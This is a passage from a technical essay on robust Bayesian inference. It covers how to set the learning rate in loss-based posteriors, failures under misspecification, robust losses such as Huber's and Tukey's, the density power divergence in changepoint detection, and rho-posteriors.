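The method reduced the average prediction error on all three real data sets, each with errors added to 20% of the outcomes. On two of them, it estimated that about 21% of the outcomes were contaminated, and refitting without the flagged points worked almost as well as knowing which outcomes had been altered. The results for the third, California house prices, were less reliable. The average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97, but the error varied widely between the five random splits, largely because one split had an extreme input. The average log-loss was slightly worse than for ordinary Bayes. The estimated contamination was 24%, perhaps because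 a straight-line model also fits some unaltered house prices badly.

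## How much weight the loss should get in the update

A noise model fixes the learning rate η, but an analyst who starts from a loss has to choose it some other way. A poor choice can ruin the update even when the data contain no outliers.

### Why log-loss has a scale and an error count doesn't

With log-loss, η = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Any other value raises each outcome's probability to the power η, so the results generally don't add up to 1. For a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, η = 2 turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82.

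An error count has no natural scale. One analyst might count each mistake as 1, while another counts it as 5 because it costs five dollars. The loss enters the formula only through its product with the weight η, so the second analyst gets the same posterior with an η one fifth as large. The loss alone doesn't determine what that product should be.

Suppose three classifiers have equal prior probability and make 10, 12 and 30 errors on the same cases. The table gives their posterior probabilities.

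| η | 10 errors | 12 errors | 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35.7% | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As η grows, the update approaches simply picking the classifier with the fewest errors, with the prior only breaking ties. As η shrinks to zero, the posterior returns to the prior. At η = 10, a lead of two errors, which could easily be luck, is enough to decide between two classifiers, while at η = 0.01 a lead of 20 errors barely changes their relative odds.

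### Guarantees for any sequence of data

Suppose the observations arrive one at a time, and a Bayesian predicts each one with the average of the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the current posterior. The product of these predictions is the probability that the whole mixture gave to the data:

P_mix(data) = Σₕ prior(h) × P(data | h).

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm therefore gives, for every hypothesis h,

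total log-loss of the mixture ≤ total log-loss of h + ln(1/prior(h)).

With 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, the mixture's total log loss is at most 6.9 nats higher than that of the best hypothesis, however many observations there are. This bound requires no assumptions about where the data come from.

Error counts have a similar guarantee, of the kind Steinhardt had in mind in the exchange with Yudkowsky. In each of T rounds, the learner draws one of N hypotheses from the current loss-based posterior and follows it. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single hypothesis.

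Let W be the sum over hypotheses of prior × exp(−η × total loss). It starts at 1. If the prior is equal and the best hypothesis ends with total loss L*, then W ends no lower than exp(−ηL*)/N. Each round multiplies W by the posterior average of exp(−η × loss). For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma says that this average is at most exp(−η × average loss + η²/8). If the learner's expected total loss is L, then W is at most exp(−ηL + η²T/8) at the end. Combining the two limits on W gives

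L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, η is 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186 errors, or 1.9% of the rounds. The bound would be 1,257 errors with η = 1 and 703 with η = 0.01. Setting η to 0.074 is equivalent to assuming that 48% of labels are wrong, which few people would assume about their data.

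No method can keep its excess loss over the best hypothesis from growing in proportion to √T. If one hypothesis always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and the coin is fair, any learner makes 5,000 errors on average in 10,000 tosses. The better of the two hypotheses makes about 40 fewer on average, because one side comes up more often by chance.

The log-loss guarantee doesn't grow with T because a mixture can assign an intermediate probability. Its log-loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability, which is never more than the average of the log-losses. A learner who has to follow one hypothesis at a time incurs that average.

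### Leaving the outliers out of the count

The log-loss guarantee still holds when there are outliers, but it compares the mixture only with the hypothesis that has the lowest total log-loss, outliers included. In the example of a hundred good points and one typing error at 60, the mixture's total log-loss is within 0.7 nats of that of the better-scoring bell curve, as guaranteed, but that curve is the wrong one, with mean 1.

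A more useful comparison would leave out the outliers. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) defines robust regret as the regret summed over the rounds that are not outliers, when the learner doesn't know which rounds those are.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the earlier bound also limits the robust regret. In any one round, the learner's loss can be at most 1 lower than a given hypothesis's, so removing k outlier rounds from the sum raises the regret by at most k. With 100 outliers among the 10,000 rounds, the robust regret is at most 286.

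For unbounded losses, van Erven and colleagues add a filter to an ordinary learning algorithm. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradients so far, where a gradient measures how fast the loss changes with the parameters. It skips any round whose gradient is more than twice the smallest one on the list. At most k rounds are outliers, so at least one gradient on a full list is genuine, and the algorithm never uses a gradient more than twice the largest genuine one. The filter sometimes skips good rounds, but every k + 1 skipped rounds at least double the threshold, so the total loss from skipping good rounds is proportional to k and doesn't keep growing with T.

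Combined with gradient descent, the filter gives a robust regret of at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2),

where D is the width of the parameter range and G is the steepest genuine gradient. The size of the outliers doesn't appear. With T = 10,000, going from no outliers to 100 roughly triples the bound.

They also prove that, in general, no method can avoid extra regret proportional to k, even if the losses are independent draws from one distribution. About √T outliers are therefore tolerable, but if 1% of all rounds are outliers, the average regret may not shrink to zero. However, they found that the extra regret grows more slowly than T when the data are independent draws and the outliers are defined as the most extreme few per cent of those draws.

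### A failure in classification without outliers

The update can also fail on clean data. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proved that the error rate of Bayesian classification can stay above the best attainable rate however much data arrives, even if the hypotheses form a countable list. *Safe learning* (Grünwald, 2010) describes their example, in which one hypothesis is very close to the truth in KL divergence and has a large prior probability, such as 1/2. The posterior nevertheless puts most of its weight on bad hypotheses forever, although which ones keeps changing (van Ommen, 2015, *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*).

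*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) gives a related construction that makes the mechanism easier to follow. Each input is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and each classifier outputs one of them. Suppose one classifier is wrong 10% of the time and has prior probability 10%. The others are each wrong 25% of the time, independently of one another, and the i-th has a prior of about 1/(i × (log₂ i)²).

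After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 100 errors. The chance that a given bad classifier has made none is 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴¹⁵. But the list is endless, so a bad classifier with no errors appears around position 2⁴¹⁵, where the prior is about 2⁻⁴³². If the flip rate has a flat prior, as in the last section, 100 errors in 1,000 reduce the good classifier's weight by a factor of about 2⁴⁶⁴. The update therefore favors the bad classifier by tens of billions to one, even though it will be wrong on 25% of new cases. More data will reveal its errors, but by then another bad classifier further down the list will have a perfect record.

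The flipped-label model is misspecified here because it assumes that nothing in the input predicts which labels are flipped. The other features do predict this, since each is right 75% of the time on the cases that the good classifier gets wrong. If the flips were independent of the input, a classifier could match every label only by guessing the flips correctly, and that would happen too rarely for such a classifier to overtake the good one.

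Zhu and colleagues work out how bad this can get. If the best classifier has error rate L* and the flip rate is estimated from the data, the worst-case error rate in the limit is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)),

where H(L*) = −L* log₂ L* − (1 − L*) log₂(1 − L*) is the entropy in bits. That is 28% when the best classifier has an error rate of 10%, and 5.4% when it has one of 1%. Averaging over the flip rate with any fixed prior can do at least as badly.

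### How fast η has to shrink

Fixing η in advance doesn't cure the problem either, as a bound from PAC-Bayes theory shows. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Bounds of this kind limit the expected loss of a posterior on new cases from the same distribution as the data, with probability at least 1 − δ. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, start from one due to Catoni. For losses between 0 and 1 it reads

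expected loss ≤ [1 − exp(−η × training loss − (KL + ln(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−η)],

where the training loss is the posterior's average on the n data points and KL is its divergence from the prior. The loss-based posterior minimises the right-hand side.

As n grows, the KL term for a single good classifier vanishes, and the upper bound on the error rate becomes (1 − exp(−ηL*))/(1 − exp(−η)). If L* is 10%, this bound is 22% for η = 2.20, 12.4% for η = 0.5 and 10.5% for η = 0.1. If the list of classifiers is infinite, bad ones can push the error rate arbitrarily close to these bounds. An analyst who knows that the best classifier errs 10% of the time, and uses the matching η of 2.20, can therefore end up with an error rate of about 22%.

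So η has to fall as the data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues express this with a factor λ that multiplies the KL divergence from the prior, where λ = 1 gives the Bayesian update. Any fixed λ leaves some excess error in the worst case. As the number of examples m grows, the error converges to the best attainable if λ grows without limit but more slowly than m/log m. The best choice of λ is roughly √m.

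Their posterior is again prior × exp(−η × errors), so λ translates into a learning rate:

η = ln[(1 − L)/L] / λ,

where L is the posterior's own average training error. At λ = 1, this is the flipped-label rate from the last section. With L = 10%, m = 10,000 and λ = 100, η is 0.022. If L settles down, η falls like 1/√m, the same rate as in the regret bound. The data still overcome the prior, because the total weight η × m keeps growing like √m.

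A Bayesian could get the same posterior with a special prior on the flip rate, but that prior would have to change with the sample size. For m = 10,000 and λ = 100, it gives a flip rate of one half 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times the weight of a flip rate of zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that no prior fixed in advance has this effect. They also prove that a growing λ works when the analyst estimates one flip rate for all classifiers, but whether it works when the analyst averages over the flip rate is still open.

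### What changes when the loss is log-loss

McAllester's bound is easier to read than Catoni's. For losses between 0 and 1, Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, give it as

expected loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, so the analyst may choose the posterior after seeing the data. If the prior gives 1,000 classifiers equal probability and the posterior settles on one of them after 10,000 cases, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 6.9. With probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), the true error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the training error rate.

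For log-loss, the bound has an extra term that involves the average, over the prior and over all data sets that might have occurred, of an exponential of the gap between expected and observed loss. Nobody can calculate this average from the data. The usual remedy, which Casado and colleagues describe, is to assume something about the tails of the loss, for example that they are no heavier than a normal distribution's. But someone worried about outliers is unsure how heavy those tails are.

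Capping log-loss restores a bound without such assumptions, though η = 1 is still a poor choice for it. For losses between a and b, Germain and colleagues derive a bound at η = 1 that never falls below (b − a)²/2, however large the sample. With a floor of 0 and a cap of 10 nats, that is 50 nats, five times the highest loss possible. At η = 1/√n the bound becomes

expected loss ≤ training loss + [KL + ln(1/δ) + (b − a)²/2] / √n,

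which does converge. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 cases, the added term is 0.6 nats.

### Points that fit too well

Ordinary regression can fail in a similar way. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated an outcome equal to 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus normal noise. The analyst averages over models that use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all 50 available inputs. In the misspecified version, a coin toss decides whether each point is ordinary or has its outcome and all its inputs set to exactly zero.

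The zeros lie exactly on the true line, so Grünwald and van Ommen call them in-liers, the opposite of outliers. The model's only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The KL-closest hypothesis uses the right four inputs with the right coefficients, so a Bayesian would hope to find it.

The posterior moved to models with far too many inputs. van Ommen reports a squared error about three times the best attainable until roughly 100 data points had arrived. The posterior eventually recovered, but much more slowly when there were 100 available inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover, though they have no proof for regression. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well with either number of inputs.

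This is consistent with the log-loss guarantee, which holds for any data, because the mixture had an excellent log-loss. A model with many coefficients can pass close to the noisy points, so it estimates a small noise variance. At an input of zero the coefficients don't matter, and the mixture predicts sharply and correctly. Elsewhere its predictions are off-centre, but uncertainty about the coefficients widens them enough to limit the log-loss. The mixture gains more at the zero inputs than it loses at the other points.

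The mixture can therefore have a lower log-loss than any single hypothesis in the model, even though it consists of poor hypotheses. Van Ommen calls this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. If the model and prior were right, the mixture would beat the true hypothesis by K nats or more with probability at most exp(−K). In one simulation, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single hypothesis after about 90 points, which should happen less than once in ten trillion times.

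Yudkowsky's check for bad data looks for scores that are far too poor, but here the mixture as a whole scores too well.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data:

1. Take a list of candidate values, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the loss-based posterior from the points seen so far.
3. Record the log-loss on the next point that a hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior would have on average.
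4. Choose the η with the lowest total.

Step 3 is crucial because scoring the mixture's prediction instead would reward hypercompression and tend to select an η close to 1. A randomly drawn hypothesis can't have a lower expected log-loss than the best one in the model, so a low score at step 3 means most of the posterior's weight is on good hypotheses.

In the misspecified simulations, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach a given squared error as in the correctly specified ones, which is about as good as one could hope for when half the points carry almost no information. In the main experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. Choosing the η that maximises the probability of the data (empirical Bayes) failed badly when the model was misspecified.

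Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be nasty, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. With one common prior, ordinary Bayes also worked well until they increased the share of zeros. The convergence proof for SafeBayes requires a limit on how much the log-losses of any two hypotheses can differ at a single point, and normal noise violates that limit. They recommend ordinary Bayes for someone who only wants a low log-loss.

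### Setting η so that intervals are honest

Another approach is to choose η so that the posterior has the right width. Suppose n measurements have variance σ², the loss is (x − θ)²/2 and the prior is flat. The posterior for the mean then has variance 1/(ηn), while the sample mean has variance σ²/n. These are equal when η = 1/σ². If σ² is 4 and the analyst uses η = 1, a 95% posterior interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only about 67% of the time.

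For other smooth losses with one parameter, let J be the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum, and let I be the variance of the loss's slope across data points at that minimum. The posterior variance is about 1/(ηnJ) and the sampling variance is about I/(nJ²), so they match when η = J/I. With log-loss and a correct model, I = J, so η = 1.

A single η usually can't suit several parameters. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) gives an example in which an analyst estimates two means from measurements with variances 1 and 5. The ideal values of η are 1 for the first mean and 0.2 for the second. An older rule, Fisher information matching, gives 0.6, and Onizuka's rule, weighted score matching, gives 0.33. A 95% interval for the noisier mean would then contain the true value about 74% of the time under the older rule and 87% under Onizuka's.

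*Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) compares several rules for choosing η in linear regression with squared error, using 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. Bootstrap calibration refits the posterior to many resampled data sets and adjusts η until the intervals have the intended coverage. Tanaka's method, jackknife matching, estimates the sampling variance from how each data point's loss varies with the coefficient across posterior draws. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval for one coefficient contained the true value.

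| Rule for choosing η | Constant noise, n = 100 | Constant noise, n = 800 | Uneven noise, n = 100 | Uneven noise, n = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 51% | 53% | 31% | 26% |
| Fisher information matching | 94% | 96% | 54% | 68% |
| Score matching, all coefficients | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Score matching, this coefficient only | 94% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Bootstrap calibration | 96% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
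| Jackknife matching | 94% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The correct rate was 1 with constant noise and about 0.27 with uneven noise. The rules that target the coefficient in question came close to 95% in both cases. Jackknife matching needed two posterior fits, while bootstrap calibration typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments.

SafeBayes aims at prediction rather than coverage, so its coverage figures are less alarming than they look. With constant noise, coverage near 52% corresponds to an η of about 8. Grünwald and van Ommen never tried values above 1, whereas Tanaka allowed values up to 10. A larger η narrows the posterior, which lowers the average loss of a random draw when the model is right, so SafeBayes is likely to choose an η above 1 unless the analyst caps it there.

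A robust loss still needs calibration. In Onizuka's simulations with uneven noise and 100 points, 95% regions based on Fisher information matching covered the true coefficients 45% of the time with squared error and 47% with the Huber loss. With score matching, coverage was 92% and 93%, respectively.

These rules are less useful for error counts. Tanaka's theory applies to some losses with corners, such as the hinge loss, a convex substitute for 0-1 error, and coverage in that experiment was about 95%. But 0-1 error itself is not convex and has no slope where it jumps.

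The calibrated η also approaches a constant as the sample grows, whereas the classification results require it to shrink like 1/√m. Calibration assumes a fixed number of parameters and a posterior that settles into a bell curve around the best value, so only its width remains to be set. The 1/√m rate instead protects against the hypotheses that will look good by luck when there is no limit on how many are considered. With a short list of classifiers and plenty of data, a constant η is usually safe, because the bad classifiers soon accumulate more extra loss than luck could offset.

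## Robust losses in regression and what they cost in efficiency

A learning rate sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior, but it doesn't change which hypothesis the data favour, which depends on the shape of the loss. In regression, statisticians have had good alternatives to squared error since the 1960s, and the efficiency they lose on clean data is easy to calculate.

### Four losses for a residual

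A residual is a measured value minus the predicted one. Let a be the absolute value of the residual, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The table compares squared error, which is log-loss for normal noise, with three other losses. The thresholds are the usual k = 1.345 for Huber's loss and c = 4.685 for Tukey's.

| Loss | Formula | Slope | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
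| Squared | a²/2 | a | 100% |
| Absolute | a | 1 | 64% |
| Huber | a²/2 up to k, then ka − k²/2 | a up to k, then k | 95% |
| Tukey's biweight | (c²/6)[1 − (1 − a²/c²)³] up to c, then c²/6 | a(1 − a²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | 95% |

A point's influence is proportional to the slope of its loss. For Tukey's biweight, the slope peaks at a = 2.1, then returns to zero at 4.685 and stays there, so the loss is bounded and redescending. Adding one point at 60 to a typical sample of a hundred measurements centred on 0 moves the mean by 0.59, the Huber estimate by about 0.02, the median by about 0.01 and the Tukey estimate not at all.

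The efficiencies come from a standard formula. In large samples, an estimate that minimises a total loss has variance V/n, with

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])²,

where ψ is the slope of the loss as a function of the signed residual and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. For squared error on clean data, V is 1. For Huber's loss, E[ψ′] is the share of residuals below the threshold, 0.821, and E[ψ²] is 0.710, so V is 1.05 and the efficiency is 0.821²/0.710, or 95%. The absolute loss has a corner at zero, so the formula becomes V = 1/(4f(0)²), where f(0) is the density of the noise at its centre. This gives 1.57 for the median. An analyst would therefore need about 157 measurements with the median, or 105 with Huber's or Tukey's loss, to match the precision of the mean of 100.

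According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, the statistician John Tukey considered all efficiencies between 90% and 100% nearly the same for the user. Tukey advised running a classical and a robust method side by side and thinking hard whenever their results differ enough to matter.

The thresholds only work if the analyst has a good estimate of the noise. The usual standard deviation is unsuitable because the point at 60 would inflate it, and therefore the thresholds, about sixfold. Analysts commonly use the median distance of the data from their median instead, multiplied by 1.48 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed.

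Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to image reconstruction in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, where they recover an image from noisy measurements using a generative model as the prior. They multiply each measurement's log-loss by (1 + r²/c²)^(−1/2), where r is the measurement's residual and c is a tuning constant. For large residuals the weighted loss grows linearly, as Huber's does. They prove that this bounds the influence of any corruption on the posterior when the measurements depend linearly on the image. On clean data the weights introduce a bias, which shrinks as c grows.

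### Why a bounded loss can't be convex

Huber's loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. No convex loss on the whole line can be bounded unless it is constant. Suppose a convex loss ρ is higher at v than at u, with u < v. Its slope can't decrease further to the right, so for every x beyond v,

ρ(x) ≥ ρ(v) + (x − v) × [ρ(v) − ρ(u)] / (v − u),

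which grows without limit. If the loss is higher at u, the same argument works to the left. A redescending loss can't be convex either, because its slope rises and then falls.

Convexity matters because every local minimum of a sum of convex losses is also a global minimum. Suppose six measurements equal 0 and four equal 10. Squared error has its minimum at 4, Huber's loss at 0.90 and absolute error at 0. Tukey's loss, which isn't convex, has two local minima. At 0, the four measurements of 10 each add the maximum loss of 3.66, for a total of 14.6. At 10, the six measurements of 0 do the same, for a total of 21.9. An algorithm that starts at 9 and moves downhill will stop at 10.

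A loss-based posterior has the same two peaks. With a flat prior and η = 1, the peak at 0 is about 1,500 times as high as the other, but software that starts near 10 may never reach it. The two peaks are arguably a fair description of such data. Huber's 0.90 is easy to compute, but no measurement is close to a value that would make 0.90 a natural summary.

A steeper fall in influence also raises the variance, because a negative slope of ψ reduces E[ψ′]. Huber criticises Tukey's biweight for descending too steeply. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes an earlier design that levels off before it descends. The biweight's influence curve has a slope of −0.8 at its steepest, compared with −0.5 for Hampel's example. Huber concedes that users may not notice the difference.

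### How little contamination reverses the ranking

Tukey's contaminated normal mixes two normal distributions with the same centre but different widths. Suppose 95% of points come from the one with standard deviation 1 and 5% from the one with standard deviation 10. The mean then has V = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. The median's V depends only on the density at the centre, which is 0.399 × (0.95 + 0.05/10) = 0.381, so V = 1/(4 × 0.381²) = 1.72.

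| Estimate | V on clean data | V with 5% at ten times the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.95 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| Huber | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| Tukey's biweight | 1.05 | 1.14 |

Dropping exactly the bad points would give 1.05, so Tukey's loss comes close to the best possible result here. The mean does worse than the median once about 0.6% of the points are bad.

Tukey's example, published in 1960, was much milder, and its bad points had only three times the usual spread. Hampel reports that the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% when 10% of the points are bad. At that level the mean and the median have almost the same asymptotic variance, V, of 1.80. Discarding the top and bottom 6% of the data before taking the mean keeps efficiency above about 95% at every contamination level from zero to 10%.

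Measures of spread are even more sensitive to contamination. Around 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed about whether to use the standard deviation or the mean absolute deviation. Fisher pointed out that the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient on normal data. In Tukey's model, however, contaminating 0.18% of the data, or about two points in a thousand, is enough to make the mean deviation more efficient. Two thirds of the contaminating points lie within three standard deviations of the centre, so they would not look like outliers.

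Hampel concludes from several surveys that data usually contain 5% to 10% wrong values. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8% to 12%. Even careful measurements with no obvious errors tend to have somewhat heavy tails, like Student-t distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, for which the mean is 80% to 93% efficient. Given these figures, the protection from Huber's or Tukey's loss is well worth giving up 5% of efficiency when errors are normal.

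Robust losses don't suit every question. A population's average income depends partly on a few very high incomes, so an estimate that discounts them is not estimating the average. Hampel's advice for such cases is to pay special attention to the tails "and otherwise hope and pray".

### A dial between likelihood and robustness

Losses for residuals don't apply directly to counts or waiting times. In 1998 Ayanendranath Basu and colleagues proposed a loss for any model with a density, based on what they called the density power divergence. It has a setting β above zero, and Jewson, Smith and Holmes, in *Robust Bayesian Updating*, write it as

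ℓ(θ, x) = −p(x | θ)^β / β + [1/(1 + β)] × ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+β) dz.

As β approaches zero, (1 − p^β)/β approaches −log p, so the loss becomes log-loss apart from a constant. To see what a larger β does, take the derivative of the first term with respect to θ:

−p(x | θ)^β × (d/dθ) log p(x | θ).

This is p(x | θ)^β times the derivative of log-loss. Each point contributes as it does in maximum likelihood, but weighted by a power of its own density, so a point that is very improbable under the hypothesis gets almost no weight. The second term subtracts the expected value of this weighted derivative under the model, so that the estimate still converges to the true parameter when the model is right.

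For a normal mean with variance 1, the second term doesn't depend on the mean, and the weight is proportional to exp(−βr²/2). The slope of the loss is then proportional to r × exp(−βr²/2), which peaks at r = 1/√β and falls back to zero. Putting it into the formula for V gives

V = (1 + β)³ / (1 + 2β)^(3/2).

The table shows the resulting efficiency, along with V for the same contaminated normal as before.

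| β | Residual with the most influence | Efficiency on clean data | V with 5% at ten times the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log-loss) | no maximum | 100% | 5.95 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 98.8% | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 94.1% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 83.8% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65.0% | 1.64 |

*Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence* (2016) describes the choice of β as a trade-off, with a larger β giving more robustness and less efficiency. β = 0.1 is enough for outliers that are symmetric and widely scattered, but a larger β helps when they lie on one side and close to the rest of the data. For example, if 5% of the points are at 3, the mean shifts by 0.15, the estimate with β = 0.1 by 0.12, and the estimate with β = 0.5 by 0.03.

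The gain is larger when the analyst also estimates the spread. Jewson and colleagues fit a single normal distribution to data in which 90% of the points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% have mean 5 and standard deviation 5. With unlimited data, minimizing log-loss gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which describes neither group. Using β = 0.5 instead gives a mean of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.06.

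They use a learning rate of 1 in the loss-based update, on the grounds that the loss comes from a well-defined divergence between the model and the data. For continuous measurements, however, the update still depends on the units of the data. Changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100. This only adds a constant to log-loss, but with β = 0.25 it shrinks the whole loss by a factor of 100^0.25, or about 3.2, so the data count less than a third as much against the prior. Analysts still need to standardise their data or choose η by one of the calibration rules.

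β also has to shrink as the number of measured quantities grows. For a normal mean in d dimensions, the efficiency is [(1 + 2β)/(1 + β)²]^(d/2 + 1). With β = 0.25 this is 94% in one dimension and 53% in 29, because the density of even a typical point becomes small when it is a product of 29 factors.

### False alarms in changepoint detection

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, applied this loss to data that arrive one at a time and whose behaviour sometimes changes abruptly. The usual Bayesian method keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change. At each new observation, it compares a prediction based on the current segment with one based only on the prior, as if a new segment had just begun. The second prediction is very broad, so an outlier is far more probable under it and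 the method reports a change.

Suppose the current segment predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a new segment predicts one with standard deviation 10, and the prior odds against a change are 99 to 1. A single observation of 6 multiplies the odds for a change by 5.5 million, which makes a change about 55,000 times as probable as no change.

Heavy tails don't solve this. If both predictions are Student-t distributions with ν = 4 and the same two scales, an observation of 6 is no longer enough, but one of 20 favours a fresh start by a factor of 1,800. This happens because, as described earlier, a far outlier under Student-t noise still favours the wider distribution. Knoblauch and colleagues found in simulations that Student-t errors led to much the same changepoints as normal errors.

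The paper replaces both predictive log-losses with the density power loss. In the example, with β = 0.15, no single observation can favour a change by more than a factor of about 59, which is too small to overcome the prior odds against one. The paper proves that this guarantee can be obtained for Bayesian linear regression if β and the prior probability of a change are suitably chosen and the predictive variance isn't extremely small. The same guarantee means that a real change also needs at least two observations before it is judged more likely than not.

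The well-log series, a standard test, is a record of nuclear measurements taken down a borehole to find changes between rock layers. Most earlier studies removed its outliers first. On the full record, the ordinary method gave the highest probability to an immediate change 145 times, and over 90% of these were false alarms. A more careful way of reading off the changepoints still labelled eight outliers as changes, a false discovery rate above 40%. The robust version labelled no outliers as changes, and its squared prediction errors were 10% lower.

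Knoblauch and colleagues also analysed nitrogen oxide levels at 29 monitoring stations in London. The robust method found one change, when the congestion charge was introduced in February 2003. The ordinary method again had a false discovery rate above 90%, but that figure presumably counts the charge as the only real change, which is harder to establish for air pollution than for rock. The robust method also predicted the next observation better, with an average likelihood 10% higher. The starting values of β were 0.05 for the well-log data and 0.005 for the 29 stations, in line with the effect of dimension.

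### Rho-posteriors

An older idea is to limit the log-likelihood ratio between hypotheses instead of the loss of each one. As an earlier section showed, clipping the ratio for every pair gives contradictory odds once there are three hypotheses. *Robust Bayes-Like Estimation* (Baraud and Birgé, 2017) avoids this by judging each hypothesis only by its worst comparison with another.

For one data point, let q be a rival's density divided by that of the hypothesis under examination. In place of log q they use

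φ(q) = 4(√q − 1)/(√q + 1),

which stays between −4 and 4. It is within 1% of log q when q is between 1/2 and 2, so mild evidence counts almost exactly as usual. They add up φ(q) over the data for each rival, take the largest total, and multiply the prior by the exponential of minus that total. With log q in place of φ(q), the same recipe gives the ordinary posterior, because the strongest rival is always the maximum likelihood fit. They call their version the ρ-posterior, or rho-posterior.

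The motivating example for the rho-posterior is a model in which measurements are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown limit t. If the true limit is 1 and a single stray measurement lands at 101, every limit below 101 has likelihood zero, and the ordinary posterior concentrates just above 101 however many good points there are. When the rho-posterior compares 1 with 101, the stray point counts 4 in favour of 101 and each good point counts 3.3 in favour of 1, so two good points are enough to outweigh the stray one.

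The guarantees use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H²(P, Q) = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are now the densities of P and Q. H² lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds the total variation distance. With a contamination fraction of ε, the H² between the clean distribution and the contaminated one is therefore at most ε, wherever the bad points are. KL divergence has no such limit. Baraud and Birgé prove that the rho-posterior concentrates near the truth in Hellinger distance if the model is close to it. When the model is exactly right and well behaved, the rho-posterior and the ordinary posterior converge. *From robust tests to Bayes-like posterior distributions* (2021) extends the approach to other distances, including total variation.

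Under this construction, a hypothesis's score depends on its rivals and isn't a sum over data points, so updating in two batches can give a different answer from updating once. The scores are also very hard to compute, because each parameter value needs its own search for the strongest rival. In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, Khribch and Alquier (2026) replace the maximum over rivals with a smooth average that gives most weight to strong ones. This allows PAC-Bayes analysis of the posterior and fast approximation by a simpler distribution.

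Under a condition on how much prior probability lies near the best hypothesis, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

average H² to the truth ≤ 104 × H²(best) + (384 d/n) × log(13ecn/(48d)) + 192 log(1/δ)/n.

H²(best) is the squared distance from the truth to the closest hypothesis, e is the base of natural logarithms, and c and d describe the prior, with d acting as the number of parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the outliers, which is the purpose of the method. But H² can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. If a fraction ε of the data is far-off contamination, H² is about ε/2, and 104 times that passes 1 when ε is about 2%. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 3.5 for a sample of 200.

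Most of Khribch and Alquier's simulations used samples of 200 with up to 10% contamination. The theorem is uninformative under those conditions, so the simulations are separate evidence, and they are encouraging. In a regression on waves of different frequencies, the average squared error of least squares and ordinary Bayes rose from near zero to over 2 when 10% of the noise came from a distribution with no values smaller than 6. The new method's error rose from 0.07 to 0.14. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, and on the ages of abalone, with errors added to 10% of the training outcomes, the new method was competitive with Huber regression but not clearly better, and Huber regression is far simpler.

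### Counting points outside a band

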